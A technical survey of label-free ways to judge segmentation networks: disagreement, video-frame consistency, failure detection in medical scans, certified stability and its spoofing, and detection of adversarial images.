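Checking calibration on new images requires labels, which a label-free measure is meant to avoid. Jiang and colleagues tested networks on photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. For pretrained networks, disagreement roughly matched the error in most combinations of training and test style. The exceptions were networks trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, and networks trained on sketches and tested on photographs. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, found that calibration can get worse as disagreement rises, which is when a tester most needs the estimate.

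### Accuracy on new kinds of images

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that no method can estimate the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier on new data without assumptions about how the data has changed. This holds even with a perfect description of the old labelled data and the new unlabelled data.

Consider a crude network that labels dark pixels as road and bright ones as pavement. In the labelled images, half of the pixels are road, and 90% of road pixels and 30% of pavement pixels are dark. The network is right on 80% of pixels, and 60% of pixels are dark. In a new city, 84% are dark. There are at least two possible reasons:

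- The new city has more road. If road and pavement look the same as before, 90% of the pixels must be road, and accuracy is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 88%.
- The light has changed, but a dark pixel is still road 75% of the time and a bright pixel is still pavement 87.5% of the time, as in the labelled images. Accuracy is then 0.84 × 0.75 + 0.16 × 0.875 = 77%.

The unlabelled pixels are identical in the two cases. So is the network's stability on them, under any perturbation.

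The assumptions behind a method may be close enough to the truth for its estimates to be accurate in practice. Garg and colleagues compared disagreement with their own method, which uses confidence. Their method sets a confidence threshold so that the share of labelled validation images above it equals the accuracy on those images. It then estimates accuracy on new images as the share of them above the same threshold. The table gives the average error of each estimate in percentage points.

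| Training images | New images | Disagreement | Confidence threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | A newly collected version | 4.77 | 2.85 |
| ImageNet | Natural changes, such as sketches | 6.23 | 0.80 |
| MNIST handwritten digits | Digits from other sources | 24.42 | 3.50 |
| 26 groups of objects | Unfamiliar kinds of object from the same groups | 29.56 | 18.26 |

An error of 5 points might be acceptable when choosing which new dataset to label, but an error of 25 or 30 points makes the estimate almost useless. Both methods did badly on unfamiliar kinds of object, and a new kind of vehicle could cause a similar problem for a street-scene network.

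### Consistency between video frames

Consecutive video frames show nearly the same scene, so their predicted masks can be compared without labels. *Unsupervised Temporal Consistency Metric for Video Segmentation in Highly-Automated Driving* (Varghese, Bayzidi et al., 2020) estimates how far each pixel has moved since the previous frame (the optical flow) and shifts the previous mask to match. Temporal consistency is the mean IoU between the shifted mask and the new one.

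For five networks run on driving videos, the frame-by-frame correlations between temporal consistency and mean IoU ranged from 0.54 to 0.97. The three Cityscapes videos have no labels, so the masks of HRNetv2, the most accurate network, served as the ground truth. The correlations on those videos, which include the lowest, therefore show how consistency relates to agreement with HRNetv2, and a mistake that a network shares with HRNetv2 counts as correct.

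The CamVid video has labels. The table lists the networks from the most consistent to the least.

| Network | Temporal consistency | Mean IoU | r across frames |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet38-ASPP | 88.1% | 77.6% | 0.82 |
| ERFNet | 88.0% | 80.1% | 0.74 |
| DeepLabv3+ | 80.6% | 57.0% | 0.97 |
| HRNetv2 | 75.7% | 65.8% | 0.72 |
| ICNet | 70.5% | 57.1% | 0.96 |

DeepLabv3+ shows why the comparison across frames needs to stay separate from the comparison across networks. It has the highest correlation between consistency and accuracy across frames, so its consistency is a good guide to which of its masks are bad. But among the five networks it ranks third in consistency and last in accuracy. The correlation across networks is about 0.83, but five networks are too few to support a firm conclusion. The frame-by-frame correlations are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the video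 has only 101 frames and neighbouring ones are nearly identical.

(ICNet's consistency of 70.53% on CamVid is the same, to two decimals, as its figure for one of the Cityscapes videos. It may be a copying error.)

Zhang, Borse and colleagues (2021) point out in *Perceptual Consistency in Video Segmentation* that correct masks can also get a low score if a wrong optical flow matches a road pixel with a car pixel. When an object moves out of view, its pixels have no match. Zhang and colleagues instead match each pixel with the most similar-looking pixel in the next frame. In one driving video, the matched pixels had the same true class 94.4% of the time, so this method makes some wrong matches too.

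Developers can also train directly for temporal consistency, as *An Unsupervised Temporal Consistency (TC) Loss* proposes, but this could weaken the link between consistency and accuracy. *MCDS-VSS* (2024) reports that its method improved consistency without losing accuracy, but that some earlier methods, such as TCNet, improved consistency at the expense of segmentation performance. *Spatio-Temporal Attention for Consistent Video Semantic Segmentation in Automated Driving* (2026) still uses Varghese and colleagues' metric, but alongside mean IoU on labelled images, which seems the right way to use it.

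### Finding bad masks

Hospitals often need to decide which masks a doctor should check. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues, 2024) compares several ways to do this on six datasets of medical scans, most of which included scans from new hospitals or other changes. One method trains five networks, computes the Dice score between each of the ten pairs of masks, and averages the scores. A low average flags the scan for checking.

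They mainly judged the methods by the quality of the masks that remain after rejecting the doubtful ones, because a correlation may not reflect that quality. For example, suppose four masks have errors (1 − Dice) of 0.1, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.72. We accept them one at a time, starting with the one the method rates most reliable. After each step we calculate the mean error of the masks accepted so far, and then we average the four means.

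| Order of acceptance | Rank correlation with the ideal order | Average error of accepted masks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ideal | 1.0 | 0.335 |
| First two swapped | 0.8 | 0.435 |
| Last two swapped | 0.8 | 0.336 |

Both swaps lower the rank correlation equally, but only the first does real harm, because the method then ranks a bad mask as more reliable than the only good one.

By this measure, agreement between the five networks was the best method overall. Agreement between repeated runs of a single network came a close second and takes less compute. Each run randomly switches off some of the network's units, so the masks differ slightly. On the kidney tumour and Covid scans, the five networks lowered the average error by more than 0.1 compared with the usual baseline, a single network's mean confidence. Part of that gain comes from better masks, since five networks together segment better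 than one.

The method fails when the networks agree on a mistake. In one kidney scan, they all marked tissue outside the kidneys, so the error went unnoticed. In a prostate scan with an unfamiliar device in view, the networks disagreed, and their disagreement made the failure detectable. On a Covid scan, agreement differed substantially from the true Dice score. Zenk and colleagues note that this doesn't matter for ranking masks, but it means a tester can't use agreement as an estimate of quality.

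*OpenBrain* (2026), a release of computer-generated labels for brain scans, uses agreement between three models as one of several quality checks. Another measures how much brightness varies inside each labelled region, which may catch a mask that spills into different tissue even if all three models make the same mistake.

Consistency within a single model seems to be a weaker signal, at least for models that take prompts. *Disentangling Prompt Dependence to Evaluate Segmentation Reliability in Gynecological MRI* (2026) measured how much the output of MobileSAM, a small version of SAM, depends on the prompt, using one score for the prompt's ambiguity and another for the mask's local sensitivity to it. Ambiguity had the stronger correlation with Dice on one dataset (−0.45 against −0.36), and sensitivity did on the other (−0.44 against −0.30). Even the strongest of these correlations accounts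 for only about a fifth of the variation in Dice. Still, in the first dataset, the average Dice was 0.29 for images above the median on both scores and 0.73 for images below it on both.

The network in *Spatial Lifting for Dense Prediction* (2026) produces several predictions for each input in one run, and the paper reports that their agreement correlates strongly with the true Dice score. But Cosarinsky and colleagues caution that variation between a model's repeated outputs measures its uncertainty, not the quality of the mask, so a tester has to convert that uncertainty into an estimate of quality.

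Adding confidence, as EI does, may not help in every setting. In *Beyond Ground Truth* (2026), a standard confidence score correlated at −0.14 with Dice on 500 dental images, so more confident masks were, if anything, slightly worse. Another label-free score, proposed in the paper, correlated at 0.46 with Dice.

### Why attacks are different

None of these studies compares worst-case stability with accuracy under attack across segmentation models. They use rotations, new frames, new prompts and retrained networks rather than changes chosen to do harm. An attacker searches for exceptions, so a relationship between consistency and accuracy that holds for nearly every ordinary change can still fail under attack.

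The closest figures come from Mopuri and colleagues, who tested four networks on images with a universal perturbation added. Across the networks, the overlap between the masks predicted with and without the perturbation has a correlation above 0.99 with mean IoU under attack. However, there are only four networks, ranking them by clean mean IoU gives the same order, and a universal perturbation isn't the worst one for each image.

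For accurate networks, a strong correlation between stability and pixel accuracy would partly follow from the bounds derived earlier, which imply that the two scores differ by at most the clean error rate under the same perturbation. If a set of networks all have a clean accuracy of 93%, each network's two scores are within 7 points of each other, so any large differences between networks in one score must also appear in the other. A more informative study would use IoU on small classes, or networks with many clean errors, where the bounds allow the scores to differ more.

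Accuracy on ordinary images also doesn't reliably indicate accuracy under attack. When Halmosi and colleagues attacked three Cityscapes networks, the accuracy ranking under the strongest attacks was the reverse of the ranking on ordinary images.

An attacker can also target the consistency score itself. Stability compares predictions on the clean and attacked images, so an attack that changes many predictions must lower it. A deployed system may have no clean image, though, and can then only compare predictions on the images it receives. The attacker can try to make all of those predictions wrong in the same way. If the system compares five networks, the attack can sum their losses and push all five predictions towards the same wrong mask. If the system compares rotated copies of an image, the attack can include the rotations in its search.

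Temporal consistency has the same weakness. Suppose an attacker uses the perturbation of Metzen and colleagues that always produces the same street scene. If the car is stopped and little else is moving, the optical flow is close to zero, and each wrong mask would match the previous one almost perfectly.

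## Stability checks on images seen in use

A network in use receives each image once, and an attacker may already have altered it. The tester can still check how much of the predicted mask a perturbation could change, but the reference in the stability formula is then the prediction on the observed image. If an attack has already succeeded, the reference is the wrong mask, and high stability means that this wrong mask is hard to change.

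### What a certificate still guarantees

Let x be the image that the network would have received without an attacker, and let z = x + δ be the one it did receive. If a pixel has a certificate of radius ε around z, every image within ε of z gets the same class there. Distance is symmetric, so if the attacker moved the image by at most ε, then x is one of those images and

ŷₐ(x) = ŷₐ(z)

The tester can calculate a shared-budget certificate around z without knowing x. The certificate gives the maximum number of pixels on which the masks for x and z can differ, but it doesn't identify those pixels. Smoothing certificates work the same way for the majority-vote mask, except that they have a small probability of error.

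The earlier lower bound on accuracy also applies to images seen in use. If a network correctly labels 92% of pixels in unattacked test images, and its certified stability on the incoming images averages 85%, its accuracy on them averages at least 92% + 85% − 100% = 77%. This assumes that no attacker exceeded ε and that the incoming images, before any attack, were as easy to segment as the test images.

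An attack can also remove a certificate without changing any class. In a Lipschitz network, a perturbation of size ε lowers a pixel's certified radius by at most ε. With ε = 0.1, a pixel with a radius of 0.15 on the untouched image keeps its class under every allowed attack, but its radius around the attacked image z may be only 0.05, so it can fail the check at 0.1. A pixel needs a radius of at least 0.2 on the untouched image to be sure of passing after an attack.

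None of this holds if the attacker exceeded ε, and the calculation does not show whether they did. Exceeding ε is easy, since even a change of one step out of 255 in every colour value of a 256 × 256 frame has an ℓ2 norm of about 1.7, seven times a budget of 0.25.

### Spoofed certificates

An attacker who ignores the budget can aim for a wrong prediction that has a large certificate. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, call the result a "spoofed" certificate. Their Shadow Attack allows a perturbation of any norm but penalises changes that people would notice, such as rough textures, large shifts in average colour and differences between the changes to the red, green and blue channels. The perturbation looks like soft light and shadow.

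To spoof a smoothed classifier, the attack has to make a wrong class win the vote among noisy copies of the image. It picks a wrong class and takes 300 steps to lower that class's average cross-entropy over 400 noisy copies, then repeats this for other wrong classes and keeps the best result. On the images where the classifier gave an answer, the version that could alter the three colours separately always produced a wrong prediction. A version limited to grey changes succeeded 98.5% of the time.

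The table gives the average certified radius for natural images and for attacked ones.

| Dataset | Noise σ | Natural images | Attacked images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

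Ghiasi and colleagues write that the spoofed radii are larger on average for all these models, but their figures show smaller averages for ImageNet at the two higher noise levels. To save time, they tried only ten of the 999 wrong classes on ImageNet, so a fuller search might have found larger radii. Even these smaller radii are well above zero, and a system that accepted any image with a radius over 0.3 would have accepted many of the spoofed images.

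The certificates themselves are correct. Every image within the stated radius of the attacked image does get the same wrong class, and the original image lies outside that radius. If the original has radius ρ₁ for its class and the attacked image has radius ρ₂ for a different one, no image can lie within both, so

‖δ‖ ≥ ρ₁ + ρ₂

For CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, the average radii add up to 0.65. Spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values in each image, that is about three steps per value. Spoofing may require a larger change than this minimum, but the certificates rule out only very small changes.

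Ghiasi and colleagues also attacked CROWN-IBP, a training method for networks whose certificates come from bounds on every logit. On nine small networks at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, an average of 33% of attacked images received a wrong class with a certificate. Only 28% of natural images received the right class with one. (For 2/255, the text puts the attack's success at roughly 15%, while the table implies about 46% for the small networks and 50% for the large ones.)

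In *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*, Vo, Haq and colleagues (2025) asked whether spoofing needs such large perturbations. By concentrating the changes in chosen regions of the image, they produced imperceptible perturbations on ImageNet whose spoofed radii were larger than those of the original class.

A certified radius can help an attacker in another way, by showing where searching is pointless. The attack in *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) uses this information. It found the smallest perturbation 74% more often than comparable attacks and reduced the median perturbation size by more than 10%.

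*Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness doesn't yet imply security, raises the more general objection that clean and attacked images can both have certificates. Having a certificate is therefore no evidence that an image is clean. The radius also has no fixed meaning, since it may be the distance from a clean image to an error or from an attacked image back to the right answer.

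These spoofing attacks targeted image classifiers. Segmentation may make spoofing harder, since the attacker needs large wrong margins at many pixels with a single perturbation. But summed cross-entropy could help a spoofer, because pixels that have already flipped still contribute to its gradient. With two classes, this widens their wrong margins.

### The polyp check

Massena and colleagues demonstrate a stability check without labels on an endoscopy frame from the Kvasir-SEG dataset. It has four steps:

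1. Run the network and select the pixels that it labels as polyp.
2. Group adjacent polyp pixels into regions. Their frame has one.
3. Compute a lower bound on the budget needed to change at least 90% of a region's pixels.
4. Find the largest number of polyp pixels that a budget of ε = 0.25 could turn into healthy tissue, according to the proof, and display the mask without them.

They call the last result a "vanishing attack". It is a worst case for the logits, and perhaps no perturbed frame produces it.

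Suppose a network with L = 1 predicts a polyp of 2,000 pixels. The 500 pixels near its edge have a margin of 0.005, and the other 1,500 have a margin of 0.02. Changing a pixel with margin M uses M²/2 of the squared budget, which is 0.0000125 at the edge and 0.0002 inside. The squared budget is 0.25² = 0.0625. Changing all the edge pixels uses 0.00625, and the rest is enough to change 281 inner pixels. The displayed mask could therefore lose at most 781 pixels, so certified stability on the polyp is 61%. Changing 90% of the polyp, or 1,800 pixels, would take a budget of at least 0.516.

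A surgeon shouldn't treat the 1,219 pixels left in the display as safe, since an attack with a budget of about 0.014 could change any one of them.

If the frame may already have been attacked, the same figures show that an attacker who stayed within 0.25 could have added at most 781 of the 2,000 pixels labelled as polyp. The network would have labelled at least 1,219 of them as polyp on the untouched frame too, though it may have been wrong about those.

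The figures don't put an upper limit on how much an attacker could have removed. If an attack has already erased a polyp, the selected set doesn't include that polyp's pixels, and the set is empty if it was the only polyp in the frame. The set is also empty if the network missed the only polyp without any attack. In both cases the check has no region to test and can't raise an alarm, although a missed polyp is the failure that matters most to the patient.

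A tester could partly close this gap by running the calculation on the pixels labelled as healthy. If all of them have a margin of 0.05, a budget of 0.25 is enough to change the labels of at most 50 pixels, so an attacker within that budget cannot have hidden a larger polyp. If an area of healthy-looking tissue has margins of only 0.005, the limit is 5,000 pixels, about 8% of the frame, and the area may be worth re-examining.

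This extra check addresses only polyps hidden by an attacker. If the network confidently labels a flat polyp as healthy tissue, its margins there are large and the frame passes the check. Finding that polyp requires evidence from outside the network's prediction, such as a doctor's reading or the output of a different model that doesn't make the same mistake.

### The definition in ISO/IEC 24029-2

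ISO/IEC 24029-2, a 2023 international standard on formal methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks, uses "stability" in a broader sense. A stability property expresses how much a network's output stays the same as its inputs vary over a specified domain. Under the standard, one can ask whether the output's variation stays under a threshold or how large the stable domain is. These questions resemble those about worst-case stability and the stability radius.

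According to the standard, checking stability over a domain where the network's behaviour is supposed to hold helps to check whether its performance can hold there too. For the polyp check, the domain is the set of frames within 0.25 of the observed one. If the network is stable over this set and segments the observed frame correctly, it also segments the other frames correctly, provided the tissue is the same in all of them, but if it misses the polyp in the observed frame, it misses it in the others too.

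### Inconsistency as a sign of attack

Another kind of check tests whether an image has already been attacked. Perturbations often depend on the exact image that the attacker optimised, so cropping or otherwise altering the image may weaken them. If the prediction then changes a lot, the image may have been attacked.

In *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation*, Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2018) cut two overlapping 512 × 512 pixel patches from an image, the second offset from the first by 32 to 64 pixels in each direction. They segment each patch separately and compute the mean IoU between the two predictions on the shared area. They repeat this for K random pairs, average the scores, and flag the image if the average is below a threshold, which they set at the lowest score found on a sample of unattacked images.

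They tested two attacks, DAG and Houdini, on Cityscapes images and on driving scenes from the BDD100K dataset. The attacker tried to turn the mask into a picture of Hello Kitty, a single colour or, on BDD100K, a street without cars. They measured detection by AUC, the probability that a random attacked image looks less consistent than a random clean one. Against Houdini on Cityscapes, one pair of patches gave an AUC of 92% to 97%, depending on the network and the target, and five pairs gave 100%.

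The blur test, which compares the masks before and after blurring the image, detected ordinary attacks about as well as the patch test, but did worse against an attacker who knew about the test. When Xiao and colleagues built the blur into the attack, the blur test's AUC fell as low as 0%, which means that the attacked images looked more consistent than the clean ones. For the patch test, the attacker optimised the whole image and K random patches together. The AUC stayed near 100%, probably because the defender chose patches that the attacker hadn't prepared for.

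(They limit these adaptive attacks to an "L2 distance" of 0.06 and explain that anything larger would be very visible. As a total over a Cityscapes image, 0.06 would be invisible, so the figure is probably an average per colour value, or about 15 steps. At full resolution that is a total ℓ2 norm of around 150, far outside any certificate for these images.)

The patch test still has two weaknesses. First, it may miss small changes. An attack that replaces the whole mask can cause inconsistencies in many places, but one that erases a distant pedestrian might affect few pairs of patches and barely change the average. Second, the test relies on attackers having difficulty finding perturbations that produce consistent but wrong predictions. An attacker who drew new random patches at every step might find them.

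Xiao and colleagues also found that images attacked on one network rarely fooled another with the same architecture but different starting weights, even though the original network gave at least 96% of pixels the label the attacker wanted. A second network could therefore reveal an attack by someone with access to only the first.

In *AEGIS*, a 2026 detector for image classifiers, Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet (2026) combine several signs of instability. The system makes ten altered copies of the image by flipping, warping, brightening, blurring, masking or compressing it. Two of its five measurements come directly from the predicted classes:

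- The flip score is the share of copies whose class differs from that of the received image. It is one minus stability, averaged over the ten changes.
- Prediction inconsistency is the share of copies that disagree with the most common class among the copies.

If the network labels the received image "dog" and all ten copies "cat", the flip score is 1 and the inconsistency is 0. An attack that every alteration breaks should produce this pattern. If the copies split evenly between the two classes, both scores are 0.5, which may only mean that the animal is hard to recognise. The other measurements are the entropy of the class probabilities and the similarity of the network's internal features at two depths.

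AEGIS adds a separate network trained to recognise types of attack and a final classifier that also outputs an uncertainty estimate. The table gives the AUC for telling attacked images from clean ones on Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64 × 64 pixel photographs.

| Attack | AUC |
| --- | --- |
| FGSM (one gradient step) | 96.1% |
| PGD (many gradient steps) | 94.2% |
| Patch | 91.0% |
| Changes to texture or context | 89.4% |
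| Rotation, scaling and warping | 88.3% |

Only part of this performance comes from instability. Without the instability features, the overall AUC fell from 92.1% to 88.7%, so the rest of the system does most of the work. The AUC was 86.5% on a combination of PGD and geometric changes that the system hadn't met in training. Boughdiri and colleagues report no attack aimed at the detector itself, the kind that defeated the blur test. (They also state that the final classifier trains only on clean images, which leaves it unclear how it learns to name five types of attack.)

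A pixel's class can also change between patches of an unattacked image. When Xiao and colleagues mapped how often this happened, the changes clustered at the edges of objects. Fog, blur or an unfamiliar object may have the same effect over a larger area. The published scores come from comparing attacked and unattacked images from the same datasets, so a threshold set on images of clear streets might flag many foggy ones as attacked.

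False alarms matter more when attacks are rare. The attack-recognising network in AEGIS catches 89.6% of attacked images and wrongly rejects 3.8% of clean ones. If one image in a thousand is attacked, then in a million images the network catches 896 of the 1,000 attacked ones and also rejects about 38,000 clean ones, so only 2.3% of the images it rejects were attacked. Many of the false alarms might still be useful, because a clean image that the network misclassifies may need checking anyway, but the operator shouldn't treat an alarm as proof of an attack.

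### Responding to an unstable region

The simplest response to a failed check is to withhold the prediction. For one street scene, Massena and colleagues display only the groups of pixels that pass the check at ε = 0.1 and leave the rest white. A driving system could slow down when a white area lies in its path, or treat the area as an obstacle. A hospital system could outline the unstable region for a doctor to examine.

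Boughdiri and colleagues suggest similar uses. An autonomous shuttle would reject a frame when the detector's uncertainty is too high, slow down or stop, and record the measurements that caused the alarm. Uncertain images could also go to a person for review. The researchers ran all their experiments offline and didn't measure whether the system is fast enough for a vehicle, or whether stopping and human review improve the outcome.

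For segmentation, the closest evidence is the comparison by Zenk and colleagues, which supports sending a scan to a doctor when several networks disagree on it. But it didn't test certified stability under attack, and it scored the masks that remained after such scans were set aside, without measuring what doctors did with those scans.

Live video leaves less time for review. At 25 frames a second, a false alarm rate of 3.8% would average almost one false alarm a second. Requiring several unstable frames in a row would reduce interruptions, but a polyp may be in view too briefly to meet that requirement. An attacker could also trigger alarms by lowering the margins without changing any class, so that the shuttle keeps stopping or the doctor starts to ignore the warnings.

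The opposite risk is that people overtrust the regions that pass. *Et Tu Certifications* warns that certificates may give users unfamiliar with these models a false sense of security. A surgeon who sees "61% stable" next to a polyp could easily read it as a 61% chance that the polyp is real. A label such as "an attack of this size could remove up to 39% of this outline" would be harder to misread. The display should also state that the check doesn't look for missed polyps.
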